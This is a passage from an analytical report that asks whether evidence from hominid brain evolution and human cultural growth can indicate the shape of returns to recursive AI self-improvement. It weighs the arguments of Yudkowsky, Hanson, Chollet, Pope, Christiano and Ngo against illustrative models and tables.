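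In most simulated conditions, brains grew to a moderate size and stopped, because the burden of more tissue outweighed the benefit of the knowledge it could store. In a narrow range of conditions, brains, knowledge and group size kept growing together. This required accurate copying from one generation to the next, ancestors who were already good at learning by themselves, surroundings in which knowledge brought large benefits, and a mating system that kept a few males from fathering most of the young. The simulation also produced links between brain size, group size and length of childhood that resemble those among living primates.

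This route is the closest to the partial loop in the model. As an example made up for this report, suppose each skill gives its owner 1% more children, and a slightly larger brain lets her remember 5% more of what her group knows. In a group with ten skills, the larger brain adds half a skill, or 0.5% more children. In a group with thirty, it adds one and a half skills, or 1.5% more children. If a group's knowledge grows in proportion to its members' capability, selection for larger brains does too, and b is 1.

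This changes the intensity of selection and what it favours, but not how mutations arise. A brain that is good at storing and copying what others know may be no better at inventing, which an AI must do to design its successor. So some of the extra selection would have favoured an ability that matters less for self-improvement.

The simulation shows that such feedback is possible, but not that it happened. Muthukrishna and colleagues chose the advantages and disadvantages, and small changes in them determine whether runaway growth occurs. Culture can also weaken selection, because someone who could never have discovered how to make a bow can still copy her neighbour's, just as an organism in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation could learn a connection setting that its genes had not fixed.

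Recent history also shows that the feedback between knowledge and selection for larger brains doesn't continue indefinitely. People have accumulated knowledge faster since farming began than at any earlier time, yet brains have shrunk since the late Palaeolithic, and Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on the variants that affect brain volume. Writing may have made it less important to remember everything, but most people have been able to read for only a century or two.

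### Can evolution get better at evolving?

Eric Baum's objection that evolution "evolves to evolve better" has since become more precise. Biologists call a species' capacity to produce useful variation its evolvability. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue that evolvability can improve much as a neural network learns.

In a developing animal, genes switch one another on and off, and mutations can strengthen or weaken those influences. If selection repeatedly favours animals in which two features are both large or both small, mutations that link the two features will spread, because they make the favoured combinations more common. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar rule for the brain, in which nerve cells that are active together strengthen their connections. In simulations that Watson and Szathmáry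 review, networks of genes that had evolved under several alternating environments could later reproduce any of the forms that selection had favoured. They could also complete a form from a part of it, as a neural network can fill in a damaged picture.

The gain in speed can be very large. To give this report's own example, suppose that a bigger brain region is useful only with a bigger blood supply, and that a mutation enlarging either one occurs in one birth in 10,000. If the mutations are independent, both occur in one birth in 100 million. If earlier selection has linked the two traits, a single mutation can enlarge both in one birth in 10,000.

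This changes the search, because mutations become more likely to produce something useful. But selection still favours links that were useful in the past, and they help in new conditions only if those conditions resemble the old ones in some way. Watson and Szathmáry think the links often do help, for the same reason that a student who has solved many problems can solve a new one of a similar type.

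None of this requires intelligence. A plant that has spent millions of years in changing climates could become more evolvable in the same way. Past selection makes later selection more effective, which bends the returns curve upward but doesn't make the supply of effort depend on capability.

Hominids also inherited most of their evolvability. The basic way a mammal's brain develops is far older than the split between humans and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees share it. Hominid genomes may have become somewhat easier to improve during the last six million years, but that is a short time compared with the hundreds of millions of years that had already shaped animal development.

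### How much stronger would selection have to become?

This leaves stronger selection for intelligence, through mate choice or culture, as the most plausible source of a feedback loop while brains were growing. If capability grew with the square root of cumulative selection and tripled, as brain volume did, selection would have had to become three times as strong for capability to keep growing at a steady rate.

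The thousandfold increase in selection that Yudkowsky considered could be consistent with returns that fall much more steeply. If selection strengthened that much while capability rose tenfold in a straight line, b would be 3 and a would be 1/4, so doubling capability would take sixteen times the total effort. If capability also rose a thousandfold, b would be 1 and a would be 1/2.

Even a threefold increase in selection would be small in absolute terms, because very weak selection is enough to explain the fossils. Hawks calls the steady growth of the brain a puzzle because even mild selection in one direction should have produced the full increase much sooner. In the earlier example with 1,000 genes, if people had 1% more children for each standard deviation of brain size, brains would grow by about 1.1 cubic centimetres per generation. The actual increase from a typical *Homo erectus* to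 a typical *Homo sapiens* averaged less than 0.005 cubic centimetres per generation over 85,000 generations. On the same assumptions, that requires only 0.004% more children per standard deviation.

Tripling that advantage would bring it to only 0.012%. Selection on brain size also depends on the difference between two larger effects, the benefit of thinking better and the cost of feeding and giving birth to a larger brain. If the benefit was 1.004% and the cost was 1%, raising the benefit to 1.012% would triple the net advantage. Almost anything hominids learned to do, such as cooking or hunting in groups, could have raised the benefit by that much.

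So Yudkowsky can't safely assume that selection was steady to within a factor of three, the accuracy he would need to tell a = 1 from a = 1/2. If brain size instead followed a moving optimum, the pace of its growth depended on how fast hominids' food, tools and companions changed. The climate caused some of those changes, and the hominids caused others.

The fossils don't distinguish between these causes, and DNA is unlikely to help with the early part of the record. The oldest nuclear DNA recovered from a hominid is about 430,000 years old. David Reich, whose laboratory produced the 2026 study, told The Debrief that the period between one and two million years ago was the most important in human evolution, and acknowledged that ancient DNA may never reach back that far.

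## Was human culture the reinvestment loop?

People use what they know to find out more. An astronomer with a telescope learns about light, which helps her design a better telescope, and a farmer with an iron plough can feed a metalworker who makes better ploughs. These gains don't require genetic change, so human culture may have been a reinvestment loop for thousands of years even if hominid evolution never was one.

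Whether human culture was a reinvestment loop depends on what we count as the product. Human knowledge, with its tools and institutions, fits the definition because what people have already learned speeds up further learning, but the brain doesn't, because nobody has used science to build a better one. Yudkowsky, Hanson and the AI researcher François Chollet all accept that past discoveries help people make new ones, but they disagree about how much the unchanging brain slowed the process.

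### Knowledge grew while brains stayed the same

In Yudkowsky's view, brains were the protected level of human culture, the part that culture left largely unchanged. He wrote in 2008 that writing and science were powerful enough to structure human history but had only a shallow effect on the brain. Science gives people better instructions for thinking, but the same kind of brain carries them out. Knowledge can build on itself, perhaps exponentially, while the machinery that turns experience into knowledge stays the same. He said we have to look at a chimpanzee to see what different machinery does.

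A reader objected that learning does change the brain. Blind people who read Braille, for instance, devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the rules by which a brain rewires itself, not the individual connections.

The more progress depends on the quality of brains, the more a fixed brain slows a culture down. In this report's model, knowledge K grows at the rate B^b × √K, where B is the quality of brains and b sets how strongly progress depends on it. Both K and B start at 1. If brains never improve, K reaches 36 after ten units of time, whatever the value of b. The table shows what K would be if people could improve their brains as fast as their knowledge, so that B always equalled K.

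| b | Knowledge at t = 10 if brains improve too |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 |

Above 0.5, knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Yudkowsky expects an AI to grow much faster than human civilization because it could improve its own equivalent of B. In this model, he is right if b is large. But we can't estimate b from the history of culture, because brains hardly changed while knowledge grew.

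### Hanson's test

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson (2008) turned Yudkowsky's account of history into predictions. Hanson forecasts future growth from past growth in population and resource use, and his forecasts don't depend on which invention comes next. Yudkowsky had called this kind of reasoning a surface analogy. Hanson replied that he was using well-tested ideas from social science, whereas Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory.

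As Hanson reads the theory, three kinds of change speed up growth, and some matter much more than others.

| Kind of change | In biology | In human history | Predicted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new dominant optimizer | natural selection | brains with culture | largest |
| An improvement to the optimizer's protected level | cells, sex | writing, science | much smaller |
| A product that opens the way to other products | other adaptations | other inventions | smaller still |

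A fully general AI would be another new optimizer, so the theory predicts that its arrival would bring an enormous acceleration. Hanson points out that Yudkowsky gave no theoretical argument for the ranking, so we can only check it against history.

Hanson lists the most dramatic events in the fossil record as the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5 billion, single-celled organisms with more complex cells at 1.8 billion, possibly sex at 1.1 billion, and animals at 0.6 billion. Only cells and sex are also on Yudkowsky's list of changes to natural selection. Human culture should have caused one of the largest accelerations, yet Hanson thinks its first appearance is hardly noticeable beside these events. Readers disagreed. One pointed out that North America's largest mammals disappeared at about the time people arrived, and another that no earlier rock layer contains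 pottery.

Hanson puts more weight on recent history, where the data are better. He sees three great accelerations of similar size, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky's theory seems to predict that the first was much larger than the other two.

The theory also seems to imply that writing led to farming and scientific thinking led to industry, and Hanson doubts both claims. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help farming. He thinks farming began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

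### What can three accelerations decide?

Yudkowsky was surprised that anyone had tried to draw such predictions from his theory. He asked what a "capability growth rate" was supposed to measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy each day. It replaces the old kind, but a fixed supply of prey would now support about 9% fewer wolves. Better weapons might likewise leave the human population unchanged or even smaller. Population growth can therefore be a poor guide to how much optimization has occurred.

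He would prefer to measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. Sex should shorten that time, and it should let a species maintain more complicated biochemistry without mutations ruining it. Both effects would be hard to see in rocks. It isn't obvious whether sex should lead to more species or fewer, because mating also holds a population together by mixing its genes. Biologists already had trouble measuring evolutionary progress. George Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, gave the example of the liver fluke, a parasite that passes through a swimming stage, several forms inside a snail and a dormant form on grass before it matures in a sheep. If complicated life cycles were a sign of progress, the fluke would be more advanced than a frog.

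This is a good answer about the fossils, and Hanson himself says the record is too poor for a close match. Three recent accelerations are also too few to settle much. If each was equally likely to be the largest, the one that came with the first humans would be the largest one time in three by chance, so even a success for Yudkowsky's theory would have been weak evidence.

The sizes of the speedups are also hard to compare. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every fifteen years or so since industry. Growth became nearly 300 times faster with farming and sixty times faster again with industry. To measure the speedup that came with the first humans, he has to compare the growth of the human population with the earlier growth of animal brains, which is a different quantity.

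Hanson's argument about causes is stronger. People were farming in the Near East more than 11,000 years ago, and the earliest writing there is only a little over 5,000 years old, so writing can't have started farming. Yudkowsky doesn't defend the idea that it did. He replies that farming mattered because it supported a hundred times as many brains, along with specialists who didn't have to grow food. That is close to Hanson's own emphasis on scale, and it means a very large acceleration came without any change to how brains work.

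Yudkowsky argues that the growth record is too hard to interpret to test his theory, but that means it can't support the theory either. Hanson complained about this during the exchange, saying that if the abstractions couldn't be connected to history, he hoped there were other data behind them. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence a theory needs depends on how demanding the question is. Predicting the next doubling time would require a close fit to the data, but he said he was asking only easy questions, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils in rocks older than the first animals, or whether returns fall within the "narrow range" that would allow AI to improve smoothly.

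The question about AI is harder than the question about rabbits. A reader pointed out that calling the range narrow requires some estimate of how likely the different curves are. In the simple loop described earlier, where I = W^a and capability sets the rate of effort, any a below 1 makes growth slower than exponential. That is a wide range, and Yudkowsky would need evidence about returns to exclude it.

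Hanson adds that an AI able to alter its own thinking machinery might not know how to alter it usefully. Biologists can already edit an embryo's genes, but they don't know which edits would produce a much cleverer adult. Yudkowsky made a similar point when a reader asked whether people who changed their own brain genes would be in the kind of loop he meant. He expected slow returns because nobody understands well enough how genes affect brains and each round would take eighteen years. But he thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would still transform society.

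### Civilization as the loop

Chollet, who created the software library Keras, went further than Hanson in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a small vocabulary, nothing to read and few problems to practise on. On this view, civilization has been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years, and a superhuman AI would be one more contributor. Chollet thought this process had produced only linear progress because some part of the system always becomes a bottleneck.

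Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that civilization contains positive feedback, but points out that a nuclear weapon does too and that some feedback loops run far faster than others. He also rejects Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI research. He would expect progress to become perhaps fifty times faster if only the researchers thought a thousand times faster, but at most five times faster if only their computers sped up that much.

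If we put the first of those guesses into the model above, b would be about 0.57, since fifty is about 1,000 to the power 0.57. That is slightly more than the value that gives exponential growth. But speed is only one part of a brain's quality, and the estimate is only as reliable as Yudkowsky's guess. The model's √K is also an assumption. If knowledge helped less than that, the same b would give slower growth.

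Yudkowsky also gives two examples from games. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game. So a single system can sometimes overtake the accumulated knowledge of a civilization. But Go has exact rules, and the program could quickly find out whether a strategy worked, while a scientist may wait years for one experiment. People also built AlphaGo Zero with their civilization's tools, as Chollet would expect.

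In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky cites the exponential growth of world GDP against Chollet's claim that progress is linear. But he broadly agrees that physics, mathematics and medicine have not been speeding up in recent decades, which he blames on human bureaucracy. They are partly measuring different things, since GDP measures what people produce and Chollet is thinking of how well people understand the world.

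Chollet had made the case about science in more detail five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He estimated that the number of scientists doubled every fifty years between 1500 and 1900, and grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. If each equal step takes ten times the effort of the last, science has a logarithmic returns curve, the kind that leads to a fizzle. This would be important evidence if we could measure steps in physics, but Chollet relied on his general impression. He later added a note saying that an article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen (2018) provides supporting data.

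Chollet also ran a simulation to show why discoveries get harder. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and each requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100 points. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and each makes the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total impact that her effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries have a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet describes this as an exponential decline.

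The numbers fit a different curve better. By this report's calculation, total impact in his simulation should grow roughly with the square root of total effort for about the first seventeen researchers, who together produce two-thirds of the available impact.

| Researchers so far | Total impact in Chollet's simulation | Square-root curve | Exponential decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 801 | 801 |
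| 2 | 1,111 | 1,133 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 1,357 | 1,387 | 1,231 |

The difference matters because a reinvestment loop on a square-root curve grows at a steady pace with no outside help. An AI working through Chollet's field would therefore keep improving steadily until good discoveries began to run out.

Chollet reaches the opposite conclusion about a self-improving AI because he assumes that every discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If each is worth 10% less, all the discoveries the AI could ever make are together worth only ten times the first, and if each is worth half as much, only twice the first. Any process would stagnate under that assumption, with or without a loop, so the model doesn't show whether real discoveries about intelligence shrink in value that fast.

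Each round of the loop also takes longer in human culture than it might with AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time each round takes falls rapidly towards zero. A new scientist needs twenty years or more to grow up and learn what others already know, and she has more to learn as her field grows. An AI could copy what it knows to another computer. The lack of an explosion in human history is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI loop could produce one.

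### One-time gains

Yudkowsky uses the gap between humans and chimpanzees to show how much a better brain can do. But if knowledge compounds outside the brain, culture may explain much of that gap.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence and are trying to predict what hominids will do. The first expects ideas, rather than brains, to accumulate improvements. The second objects that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The first answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything it offers in return could ever be worth. He suggests several reasons why a small difference in brains might matter so much, such as learning that compounds during childhood, but he doesn't know which is right.

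In a comment on the dialogue, Hanson pointed out that people, unlike separate species, copy one another's innovations all the time, which limits how far any human group can get ahead. Yudkowsky answered that people could not copy an AI's improvements so easily, because nobody can install a better learning algorithm in a human brain.

In 2013, Yudkowsky returned to the question of how much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from brain design, in a series of objections and replies. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better. The more of the lead these facts explain, the less remains for brain design to explain. He compared this to dividing a portfolio's 20% return between shares and bonds, where a larger contribution from shares means a smaller one from bonds.

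One answer is that a better brain has to come before culture. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. But no single human brain discovered electricity and learned to use it. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking over centuries. A species can gain that ability only once, so much of the human lead may be a one-time gain.

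People may be only slightly past this threshold, though. An AI that could copy its best thinkers thousands of times and share thoughts perfectly would lose much less than people do when they talk. Yudkowsky gives a reason why this improvement might still matter less than crossing the threshold did. Suppose a civilization's success depends on how much of its thinking it accumulates. A thousand people who keep 1% of their thinking accumulate ten people's worth, which beats a hundred million who keep nothing. But a thousand who keep all of it accumulate only a thousand people's worth, while a hundred million who keep 1% accumulate a million. The example assumes the perfect sharers remain few, and an AI that could run a hundred million copies would again accumulate more. Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if only the first step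 mattered.

A similar argument is that humans have crossed a threshold of generality and can already think about anything thinkable. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a theorem to this effect. Yudkowsky finds this much weaker than the argument from communication. With endless paper and patience, a woman who couldn't grasp linear algebra could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand, but she wouldn't understand linear algebra herself.

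Together, these arguments attribute the human lead to the number of people, shared knowledge and a single jump in abstraction. They leave little for larger brains or better wiring to explain, so an AI with a better design need not pull as far ahead of people as people did of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replies that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains keep coming. He accepts that hominids crossed thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has crossed all the important ones. For example, people still cannot rewrite their own source code or expand onto new hardware.

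That is a good reason to expect that further large gains exist. It doesn't show how much design effort they would take, because the effort needed to reach one threshold is weak evidence of the distance to the next.

### Did the jump come from passing on what people learned?

Pope credits culture with nearly all of the sudden human advance. He thinks brains had long been improving smoothly, but that this made little difference until people could pass some of what they had learned to the next generation.

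To estimate how much this mattered, he assumes that a brain makes two updates a second. A 20-year generation lasts about 631 million seconds, so a person makes about 1.26 billion updates in that time, close to his figure of 1.2 billion. If one update in 10,000 becomes a lasting part of culture, about 126,000 survive for every step of biological evolution. He rounds this to 100,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are very uncertain. If one update in 10,000 became a lasting part of human culture, each person would add about seventeen lasting items a day. Hominids made similar stone hand-axes for more than a million years, so the fraction must have been far smaller for most of the record. If it were one in a billion, culture would change at about the same speed as evolution.

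Pope also counts a whole generation of selection as one update, although selection acts on many genes at once. In a model by the physicist David MacKay, a sexual population under very strong selection can gain information each generation equal to about the square root of its genome's size in bits. If 100 million bits matter, that is 10,000 bits per generation. At that rate, if a lasting brain update were worth one bit, culture would be only about thirteen times faster than evolution. Selection on hominids was much weaker than in the model, and Pope thinks a brain update probably accumulates information better than an evolutionary one, so the true ratio could be far higher. Pope's figure is only an illustration. Culture has still clearly been much faster recently, because people went from stone tools to spacecraft while their genes changed comparatively little.

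Pope infers that AI training won't produce a similar jump, because AI developers don't throw away nearly everything their systems learn. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest, so saving what they learned would add little.

He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have never been able to change their own brain architecture. He also accepts that AIs doing AI research, or gathering their own training data, could cause fast progress. But he thinks we should study those loops directly, since the human jump had a different cause. This is a sound objection to treating human history as a guide to what AI will do. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's use of the fossils, which is about brains rather than culture.

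Pope's account also leaves open why only hominids began to accumulate knowledge on such a scale. Stout and Hecht (2017) discuss a proposal by the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that cumulative culture is rare because the brain mechanisms for learning from others are hard to evolve. If so, natural selection had to improve hominid brains a good deal before culture could start to accumulate. Chimpanzees may simply have been under little selection for learning from others, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued.

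### Dividing the credit

The returns curve depends heavily on how we divide the credit between brains and culture. In this report's own illustration, humans are 1,000 times as capable as chimpanzees, the contributions of brains and culture multiply together, and hominid brains have received twice as much design effort as chimpanzee brains. On the curve I = W^a, each division of credit implies a different value of a.

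| Lead due to brains | Lead due to culture | Value of a for brains |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | none | 10 |
| 32 times | 32 times | 5 |
| 2 times | 500 times | 1 |
| 1.4 times | 710 times | 0.5 |

In the simple loop, all the rows start from the same human lead, but the top two produce an explosion, the third produces exponential growth and the last produces steady improvement.

Crediting culture also weakens part of the case against falling returns. If most of what hominids gained in so short a time came from culture, the brain's share may be small enough to fit a logarithmic curve. Yudkowsky's appeal to the steady improvement of tools and campfires has the same weakness, because hominids learned from one another how to make them. Braincase volumes avoid this problem, but they measure brain size rather than ability.

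The evolutionary record is even harder to interpret if a small change in the brain let culture begin. A little design effort would then have led to an enormous gain, and the returns curve would look very steep at that point. But the next small change might bring only a small gain, so we couldn't assume that an AI would get similarly steep returns.

Some evidence helps separate the effects of brains and culture. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised several chimpanzees among people and taught some of them more than a hundred signs, but none learned anything like full human language. A chimpanzee's brain therefore gains only a little from human culture. Chollet points to children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human abilities. MIRI's reply compares this to vision, which also fails to develop properly without light in childhood. Children have always grown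 up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could develop normally without them.

Human achievement therefore needs both a human brain and a culture, and credit can't be divided exactly between them. To draw a returns curve, we would only need to know how much more a slightly better brain achieves in the same culture. People alive today differ in roughly this way, and Chollet uses them to argue that exceptional intelligence brings no exceptional power. Yudkowsky answers that they differ too little to test this claim. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so selection would rarely favor any of them. Even von Neumann must have had much the same machinery as everyone else, so his achievements can't show what a new design would do.

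## Do returns to natural selection carry over to engineers?

Any new design for a mind will come from engineers, or from an AI doing engineers' work. Even a perfect returns curve for the hominid brain would describe only the returns to natural selection, which selects for surviving offspring rather than useful inventions and has no foresight. The course of evolution on Earth, the one planet whose fossils we can study, may also have been extraordinarily lucky. Each of these differences could make the curve for engineers a different shape.

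### When the target changes

Humans became far better than chimpanzees at technology within a few million years, and people who expect AI to improve suddenly often cite this. Christiano (2018) responds in *Takeoff speeds* that selection had hardly been acting on technological ability before then. A chimpanzee's survival depends on abilities that overlap only partly with those that make humans so successful. Evolution produced humans because of this overlap, but selection had barely acted on the other abilities, so a few simple changes might have made a chimpanzee far better at designing tools or learning from others. Once hominids lived in a way that rewarded these skills, selection could make those changes quickly.

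Christiano argues that whatever an optimizer works on tends to improve gradually, while anything else can change abruptly. Natural selection cannot look ahead to the skills that will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. AI developers will try to make systems useful throughout, so he expects usefulness to rise without a jump like the one in hominid evolution.

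A small model, made up for this report, shows how a change in the target of selection can distort a returns curve. Suppose ability at technology is general cleverness multiplied by skill at learning from others, and each of these grows as the square root of the total selection on it. If cleverness has had 100 units of selection and social learning only 1, ability at technology is 10 × 1 = 10. The animals' way of life then changes, and selection acts on social learning alone. After 3 more units, that skill has doubled, and ability at technology is 20. The next doubling takes 12 units.

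During the first doubling of ability, total effort rose by only 3%, from 101 units to 104. Fitting the curve I = W^a to those two points gives a value of about 24 for a. An engineer who aimed at technology from the start would have divided her effort equally between the two skills. Her ability would have been 50.5 with 101 units of effort and 52 with 104, so 3% more effort would have brought 3% more ability, which makes a equal to 1. Her ability would also have been well above the animals' throughout, with no sudden jump.

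If hominids went through something like this, engineers should expect much smaller returns than the gap between humans and chimpanzees suggests. The growth of the braincase is harder to explain this way. One change of target should produce a burst of growth that soon slows, but brains grew for more than two million years, and faster in later species. The target would have had to keep changing, perhaps from toolmaking to speech and then to managing larger groups.

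### Would engineers miss the same things?

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Richard Ngo, 2020) divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo gives the first claim a 50% probability and the second 30%, but admits that both are very hard to make precise.

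A reader commenting on Ngo's post pointed out that if the argument requires both claims, it is about 85% likely to fail on these numbers. That figure assumes the claims are independent, but Ngo thought they were closely tied. Without that assumption, his numbers are consistent with any chance of failure from 70% to 100%. Yet he had moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden jump, because he thought such a narrow dispute left out most of what matters. He also noted that Christiano's gradual version of AI progress is still much faster than any mainstream forecast.

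The first claim depends on why other animals have so little culture. Ngo considers three explanations and gives each a rough probability of being the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is of little use without human-level abilities of other kinds | 40% | usefulness may jump even if developers always aim at it |
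| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% | the human jump came from a change of target |
| It is too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | important skills may arrive quickly once AIs have the prerequisites |

Copying errors illustrate the first explanation. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes on the tenth copying, on average. At 95%, it comes on the twentieth. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. A reader replied that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house. Each skill might therefore have its own threshold while the number of skills that animals can pass on rises smoothly. Ngo agreed that this was a good point but thought accurate copying would matter more when some skills build on others.

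Christiano offers the second explanation. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener risks being deceived, so the first steps toward language may have brought few extra children. Ngo doubts that this was a complete barrier, because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that breeders could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

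In the same discussion, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to treating the lack of culture as an evolutionary oversight. He compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then needs abstract algebra. Her practice helps her learn it quickly, so her algebra improves suddenly while her physics improves steadily. Nobody would call her earlier lack of algebra an oversight, because she had been studying something else. Shah preferred to avoid words such as "trying" and ask only what selection favours. He argued that natural selection did not favour early culture, while developers will favour intelligent systems. He would expect gradual progress even if developers searched as badly as natural selection does, as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness.

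Ngo proposed distinguishing the two views by asking what would happen if breeders started with monkeys and always chose those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected the monkeys to advance much more smoothly than hominids did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a jump like the hominids'. Nobody has run the experiment, and it would take far too long, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about which skills depend on which.

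Ngo's case against the second claim has more evidence behind it. Researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* (1969), a book on the limits of simple networks. Such neglect may have especially large effects in AI, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. If an insight multiplies what a computer can do, finding it ten years late means applying it to much more computing power at once. Cheaper computing would smooth out progress if it could substitute for insights. Ngo thought it had once been a substitute, but that insights had increasingly become ways of using more computing power.

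Developers may not be able to aim at usefulness directly, either. They set up a training process that adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its score on some measurable task. Ngo's example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that OpenAI trained to predict text in the hope that this would produce more general skills. A skill that training does not score could appear suddenly, as technology did among hominids. Christiano accepts that this often happens within a single training run, but he doesn't think it happens across the field, where developers compare finished systems and keep the useful ones.

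A constant aim makes jumps less likely but doesn't rule them out. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to assume that engineers would produce a jump like the human leap in technology. It is less helpful for judging whether returns would rise or fall with a constant aim, which is what readers of a returns curve want to know.

### Foresight and the rotating wheel

Natural selection has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times. One is in ATP synthase, the molecule that makes ATP, which cells use for energy. Wheels are very efficient, but they are hard to evolve, especially if an animal has to grow them from living tissue, because selection keeps each small change only if it already helps the animal survive. An engineer can picture the whole wheel and fix its problems before building anything.

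Yudkowsky infers that natural selection, which has no foresight, should get stuck in places where engineers can use foresight to keep making progress, and that the reverse should be rare. He concludes that engineers should get higher returns on total effort than selection does at every level of capability, and that selection's only advantage is having started much earlier.

He then tests this rule on an imaginary history in which engineers work for eighty years and build an AI that is as intelligent as *Homo erectus* but still not clever enough to help much with its own design. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if they needed another ninety years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because selection took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* from nothing than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*.

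He admits that an upper limit on difficulty does not exclude this history. The table is this report's own calculation, based on 500 million years of selection on brains before *Homo erectus* and 1.7 million years afterwards, with eighty years allowed for engineers to complete the first step in every row.

| Engineers' time for the second step | How much faster than selection on the first step | How much faster than selection on the second step |
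|---|---|---|
| about 3 months | 6.25 million times | 6.25 million times |
| 90 years | 6.25 million times | 19,000 times |
| 80,000 years | 6.25 million times | 21 times |

Engineers are faster than selection on both steps in every row, but the second step may take them three months or a thousand times as long as the first. The limit rules out almost nothing, because engineers are so much faster than selection that the difficulty they face could rise steeply and still stay below it.

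Engineers' advantage over natural selection does not fix the shape of their returns curve either. Suppose selection gets linear returns, I = W, and engineers need only W²/1,000,000,000 units of effort wherever selection needs W. Engineers then need a thousand units for a design that took selection a million, and 250 million for one that took selection 500 million. They need less effort than selection for any design that took selection under a billion units. But their own returns follow a square-root curve, so an AI that inherited their methods and worked on itself would improve at a constant rate in the simple loop, not exponentially as one would have expected from the fossil record.

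Yudkowsky answers that getting from eighty years to ninety is improbable, because the engineers' advantage over selection would have to shrink about 330-fold just after *Homo erectus*, and nothing we have observed suggests such a change. He also argues that human and chimpanzee brains are so similar that anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* brain would already have a cortex, a cerebellum and a working visual system. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake, and finds it hard to believe that engineers could bake the cake and then struggle with the icing.

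The comparison is persuasive if engineers build something like a brain. But they may match *Homo erectus* on many tasks by other means, as chess programs matched human players without thinking as people do, and those means might not extend to the rest of human ability. Yudkowsky says he would conclude this if someone from the future told him that both steps had taken equally long.

The wheel also counts against the assumption that the engineers' advantage is constant. People have made wheels for more than five thousand years, while selection has almost never produced one. Yudkowsky notes that engineers had not yet built a machine that fully reproduces itself, though selection produced self-reproducing organisms near the beginning of life. The engineers' advantage therefore varies enormously between designs. He expects the two curves to differ irregularly somewhere, though he considers any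 particular irregularity unlikely. That is reasonable for judging whether one exact history will happen. Estimating the value of a from the fossils is more demanding, because a moderate irregularity almost anywhere would change the estimate.

### Could engineers simply repeat evolution?

If engineers could run natural selection as easily as nature did, they could always fall back on it, so their task could never be harder than selection's. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated how much computation this would take in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10^24 insect neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25.

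A computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to simulate that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how detailed the neurons were. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that rate even the lowest estimate was a century away.

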